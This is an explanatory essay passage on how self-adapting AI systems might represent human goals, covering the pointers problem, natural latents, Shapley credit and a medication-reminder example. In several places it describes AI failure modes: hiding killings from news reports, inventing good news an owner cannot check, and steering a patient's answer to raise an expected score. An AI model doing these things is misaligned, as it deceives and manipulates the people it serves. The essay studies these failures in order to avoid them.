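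A person can handle such a crisis by going back to the reason for the goal. Wentworth's essay *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025) gives the example of a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. If the hens turn out to peck one another in circles, there is no third place. The farmer can try to make them form an order, or ask why he wanted this and pursue that aim another way. A machine could do the same only if its representation of the goal included the reason. The upward links of a goal model record reasons, so a service whose subgoal has lost its meaning could look for another way to achieve the goal above it.

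### Variables in people's own models

People also have models of the world, and their goals refer to things in those models. Consider a patient who takes a "blood thinner" and wants her blood to be thin. Such drugs make blood clot less easily but barely change its thickness. The service's medical model might include a variable for blood thickness, but that isn't what she needs the service to look after. She presumably wants to avoid a stroke, although she didn't say that.

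Wentworth's earlier essay *The Pointers Problem* describes the general difficulty. What people value depends on *latent variables* in their models of the world, which they infer rather than observe directly. A patient sees her daughter smile and infers that her daughter is happy, and she cares about the happiness more than the smile. She also cares whether her daughter really is happy, even if she will never find out. Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these variables, and what "correspond" means.

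Some of the variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A machine could make this person believe that the ghosts are happy, but that isn't what the person wants, and there are no ghosts to make happy.

If the machine adopts the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes, and might try to thin the patient's blood. But if it uses its own, better model, that model may not include the variables she cares about.

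Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and one of those worlds contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person ranks that world as highly as the others. If the pictures include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, but the machine may learn only to keep killings out of the news. If people ranked the machine's possible actions instead, they would have to predict the effects of each one. They don't have the time or a good enough model of the world to do that, and some actions may involve things their models don't include, just as a medieval farmer's model wouldn't have included genetic engineering.

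The problem isn't hopeless, because many human concepts match patterns in the world. Wentworth gives the example of trees. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. How much this helps in practice depends on how many of the things people care about also match such patterns.

### Concepts that two models share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give exact conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole relation between the observations, so that anyone who knows its value can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is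 guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if she could also work out its value from either observation alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

In the proof, Bob might use the first observation itself as his latent variable, since it trivially accounts for everything it has in common with the second. He might equally use the second. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it. Conversely, if each observation alone determines Alice's variable, then her variable is part of what the observations have in common. Whatever variable Bob uses has to carry everything they have in common, so it determines Alice's variable too.

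Temperature is their standard example. Two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so either one reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk gives no information about the other. A patient's fever roughly fits this pattern if she has two good thermometers, since either one reveals it. Her annoyance probably doesn't, because she may be curt with the service one morning and unplug it on another, and neither act alone is enough to tell whether she is annoyed. A machine could still have the concept of annoyance, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

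The theorem still applies when its conditions are only approximately met, which matters because interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Its assumption that both agents make the same predictions is more restrictive. The patient with the wrong theory of blood would predict different test results than the service would, so the theorem doesn't cover her.

Wentworth and Lorell think that people and neural networks already share many concepts. Babies learn a word from a few examples, which suggests that they have a likely meaning in mind before they hear it. Networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different networks largely converge on similar internal representations. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude changed its answer about the number of legs to match, which supports the idea of shared concepts in simple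 cases. But the match is incomplete. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that earlier language networks distinguished people from other named things, as we do, but also made distinctions outside the standard categories, such as between large and small numbers.

A recent test gives less reason for confidence. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested language models on Concept, a board game in which players guess a word from another player's clues. People succeed more than 90% of the time, while no model exceeded 40%. The models had trouble interpreting what the other player intended and correcting their first guesses as new clues arrived. They did worse in Dutch, French and Spanish than in English. The models may still have had the right concepts, since a model could have a good concept of a bicycle and miss a clue to it. But a service has a similar task when a patient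 hints at what she wants, and it too may have the right concept and still settle on the wrong one.

There is also reason to expect the match to be worst for the concepts that matter most. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that AI systems may use human-like concepts for many things, but some concepts, such as love, may be less natural for them. The same may be true of independence and dignity. So far, the theory offers little help in deciding such cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents has too few examples worked out in precise detail, and that its mathematics is only loosely tied to the different kinds of concept.

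In the discussion of *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, one reader asks why values should be harder to point to than other complicated things, and argues that a machine often best learns to represent something hard to specify by training on a broader task that requires it, then specialising. Predicting human writing is such a task, because a system can hardly predict what people write about their parents' old age without some concept of independence. This is a good argument that a language model will have a usable concept, but it doesn't show that the concept will withstand over-optimisation, when a system searches thousands of possible changes for the one that best fits the concept.

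How much this matters depends on how hard the system searches. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that imperfectly human motivations are a real problem for a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but that people don't need to build such systems. A reminder service that chooses among eight structures can use a rougher concept of independence than one that rewrites its own code every night.

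### Credit for parts

A goal that refers to the right thing must still guide changes to the system. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, argue that an agent can't learn goals separately from learning to detect the effects of its own actions, because it has to compare the two in the same terms. They describe reward roughly as

reward = −(distance between the goal and the effect of the action)² + other terms

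where the other terms depend only on the situation or only on the action. They prove that an agent can re-express any reward function in this form, and so extract goals from rewards. But the goals inherit the faults of the reward. A service that learned this way from acknowledgements would end up with a goal about acknowledgements and a detector for button presses.

Even a service that could detect the right effects would need to divide the credit for them. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member's share is how much the group's achievement changes when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

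A patient might judge the service to be worth 0 points to her with neither speech nor repetition, 0 with speech alone, 2 with repetition alone and 6 with both.

| Order of switching on | Speech adds | Repetition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, then repetition | 0 | 6 |
| Repetition, then speech | 4 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 2 | 4 |

The credits add up to the full 6 points. Shapley's rule is the only one that always does this and also gives equal credit to parts that contribute equally, gives no credit to a part that never adds anything, and ensures that a part's credits for separate scores add up to its credit for the sum of those scores.

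The property of adding up across scores is useful when a goal has subgoals. Suppose the patient's points combine a score for doses with a penalty for noise:

| | Speech alone | Repetition alone | Both | Credit to speech | Credit to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Noise | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The service can now identify repetition as the source of most of the benefit and most of the annoyance, so it might look for a less intrusive way to repeat. The totals alone would not suggest this.

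The credits don't show how much the total would fall if the service switched a part off. Two parts that worked independently, worth 2 and 4 alone and 6 together, would get the same credits. Switching off speech would then lose 2 points, but for this patient it loses 4, because the total falls from 6 to 2. If speech also used battery power worth 3 points, a service that compared those 3 points with speech's credit of 2 would wrongly switch speech off.

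The numbers also don't show why the parts work better together. Perhaps the patient is usually in the kitchen when the first message comes, and only a repeated voice reaches her. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (Ho, 2022) separates an object's function, or purpose, from its functioning, which is how its parts achieve that purpose. A kettle's function is to provide boiled water, and its functioning includes the flow of electricity through a heating element. Ho argues that a system needs an explicit causal description of the functioning, with terms that ultimately refer to things in the world. With such a description, it could recognise that an unfamiliar object can serve a known purpose, as a person can see that a box will do as a chair. A service that had stored "the patient must notice the message from another room" could consider a flashing lamp for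 someone who is deaf, an option it couldn't derive from a credit of 2 for speech.

Calculating exact credits also requires the value of every combination of parts, but a system with many parts can estimate the credits from a sample of orderings of the parts.

### The owner's experience

A more ambitious idea is to represent the goal as a model of the person. Sanz and colleagues hold that what matters to any agent is the sum of its experiences over time, including those it can expect. They propose that a machine should predict the experiences its owner would have after each possible action, and use those predictions to choose what to do. Such an oven would need no rule about cooking times, because it would turn itself off when it predicted that cooking any longer would make dinner disappointing for its owner.

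The proposal has three advantages. It puts doses and noise on one scale, because the patient experiences both the annoyance of a sixth reminder and the effects of a stroke. It could also cover effects that no designer had listed. And since it sums over time, a change that pleases the patient today but makes her ill next year would score badly.

Sanz and colleagues see a serious practical problem in predicting the owner's experiences. Experience in animals may arise from many interacting parts of the brain, with no separate component that an engineer could copy, so a machine might have to replicate the owner's whole mental architecture. They also note that an agent can perceive only what its model has prepared it to perceive. If the service's model of the patient did not include humiliation, the service would not predict it.

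The predictions would also be hard to check. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* lists a person's inner experience of happiness among the things that people value but nobody can collect as data. A service could compare its predictions with what the patient says and does, but those are proxies too.

A deeper objection is that people care about more than their own experiences. In Wentworth's example, someone wants a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out. A machine that tried only to make its owner's experiences as good as possible would invent good news whenever the owner could never discover the lie. Sanz and colleagues would reply that people just care about feeling well and having the right experiences, and that even altruism is gratifying in some way. But someone who helps a stranger usually wants the stranger to be better off, and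 would not accept a pleasant illusion of having helped. A model of the owner's experience therefore captures an important part of what the owner values, but not all of it.

### Five candidates

The table compares five ways of representing a goal.

| Representation | Refers to people's lives | Survives a new model | Records uncertainty | Gives credit to parts | Users can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
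| Scalar utility | if it scores states of the world | only with a translation | no | yes, for the total | with difficulty |
| Goal model | if the designer names outcomes | partly, because it records reasons | usually not | yes, through its links | yes, if they can read the graph |
| Distribution over utility functions | if the functions do | only with a translation for each function | yes, among the listed functions | yes, on average | by supplying evidence |
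| Written principles | yes, as the language model reads them | partly, because the words stay the same | in words | not without other tools | yes, by editing |
| Model of the user's experience | only as far as she experiences them | only if the model of her does | if it gives probabilities | yes, if it can test each combination | by reporting how she feels |

A scalar utility gives every outcome one number, which makes it easy to compute with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that much research assumes a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and notes that critics have questioned this assumption for years. For a self-adapting system, the bigger drawback is that the number doesn't record why an outcome is valued. When the old states disappear, the system can't use the number to decide what should replace them.

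A distribution over utility functions adds the missing uncertainty. In a proposal by Dewey that Hibbard describes, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from observed behaviour how much weight to give each. But *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that such an agent may influence the evidence to favour utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

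Suppose the service assigns equal probability to the patient mainly wanting quiet and to her mainly wanting help with her doses. It can satisfy the first wish to a degree of 0.9 and the second to 0.6. If it asks her which she wants without steering her answer, its expected score is the average, 0.75. If it words the question so that she is sure to say "quiet", and then scores itself by her answer, its expected score is 0.9. A record of uncertainty is safe only if the system can't raise its expected score by influencing how the uncertainty is resolved.

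Written principles are the easiest goals for most users to read and change. A reader commenting on *What Is the Alignment Problem* proposes the simple target of following the common-sense interpretation of a written prompt. A note in Wentworth's essay shows a difficulty with this. If someone asks a machine to light a candle, the goal includes not setting fire to the rest of the house, but the request doesn't mention that. Common sense supplies it, so the representation consists of both the sentence and whatever interprets it.

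A language model usually interprets such a sentence well, which is a large advance on a specification that has to match a variable exactly. But a self-adapting system may retrain or replace its language model. The sentence "help her stay independent" would then affect the service's decisions differently, even though its wording had not changed. A developer could guard against this by testing every new version of the system on cases the patient has already judged. These tests would detect a change of meaning only in situations resembling those cases.

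None of the five is enough alone, but a system could combine them. For the patient on blood thinners, the service might store the sentence "She wants to avoid a stroke and to manage her own medicine." A goal model would link each part of the device to one of these aims, and probabilities would record uncertainty about how she weighs the two. If a new medical model had no variable for thin blood, the service could drop the subgoal of thinning her blood and keep the aim of avoiding a stroke.

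The weakest point would be the connection between the sentence and the world model. The service needs a way to determine which predicted states count as the patient managing her own medicine, for instance whether a week counts if she took every dose because the device kept reminding her. She could settle that case if the service asked her, but the service would first have to detect that the case was doubtful. It would not ask if it had learned to count any dose she took with her own hand as independence.
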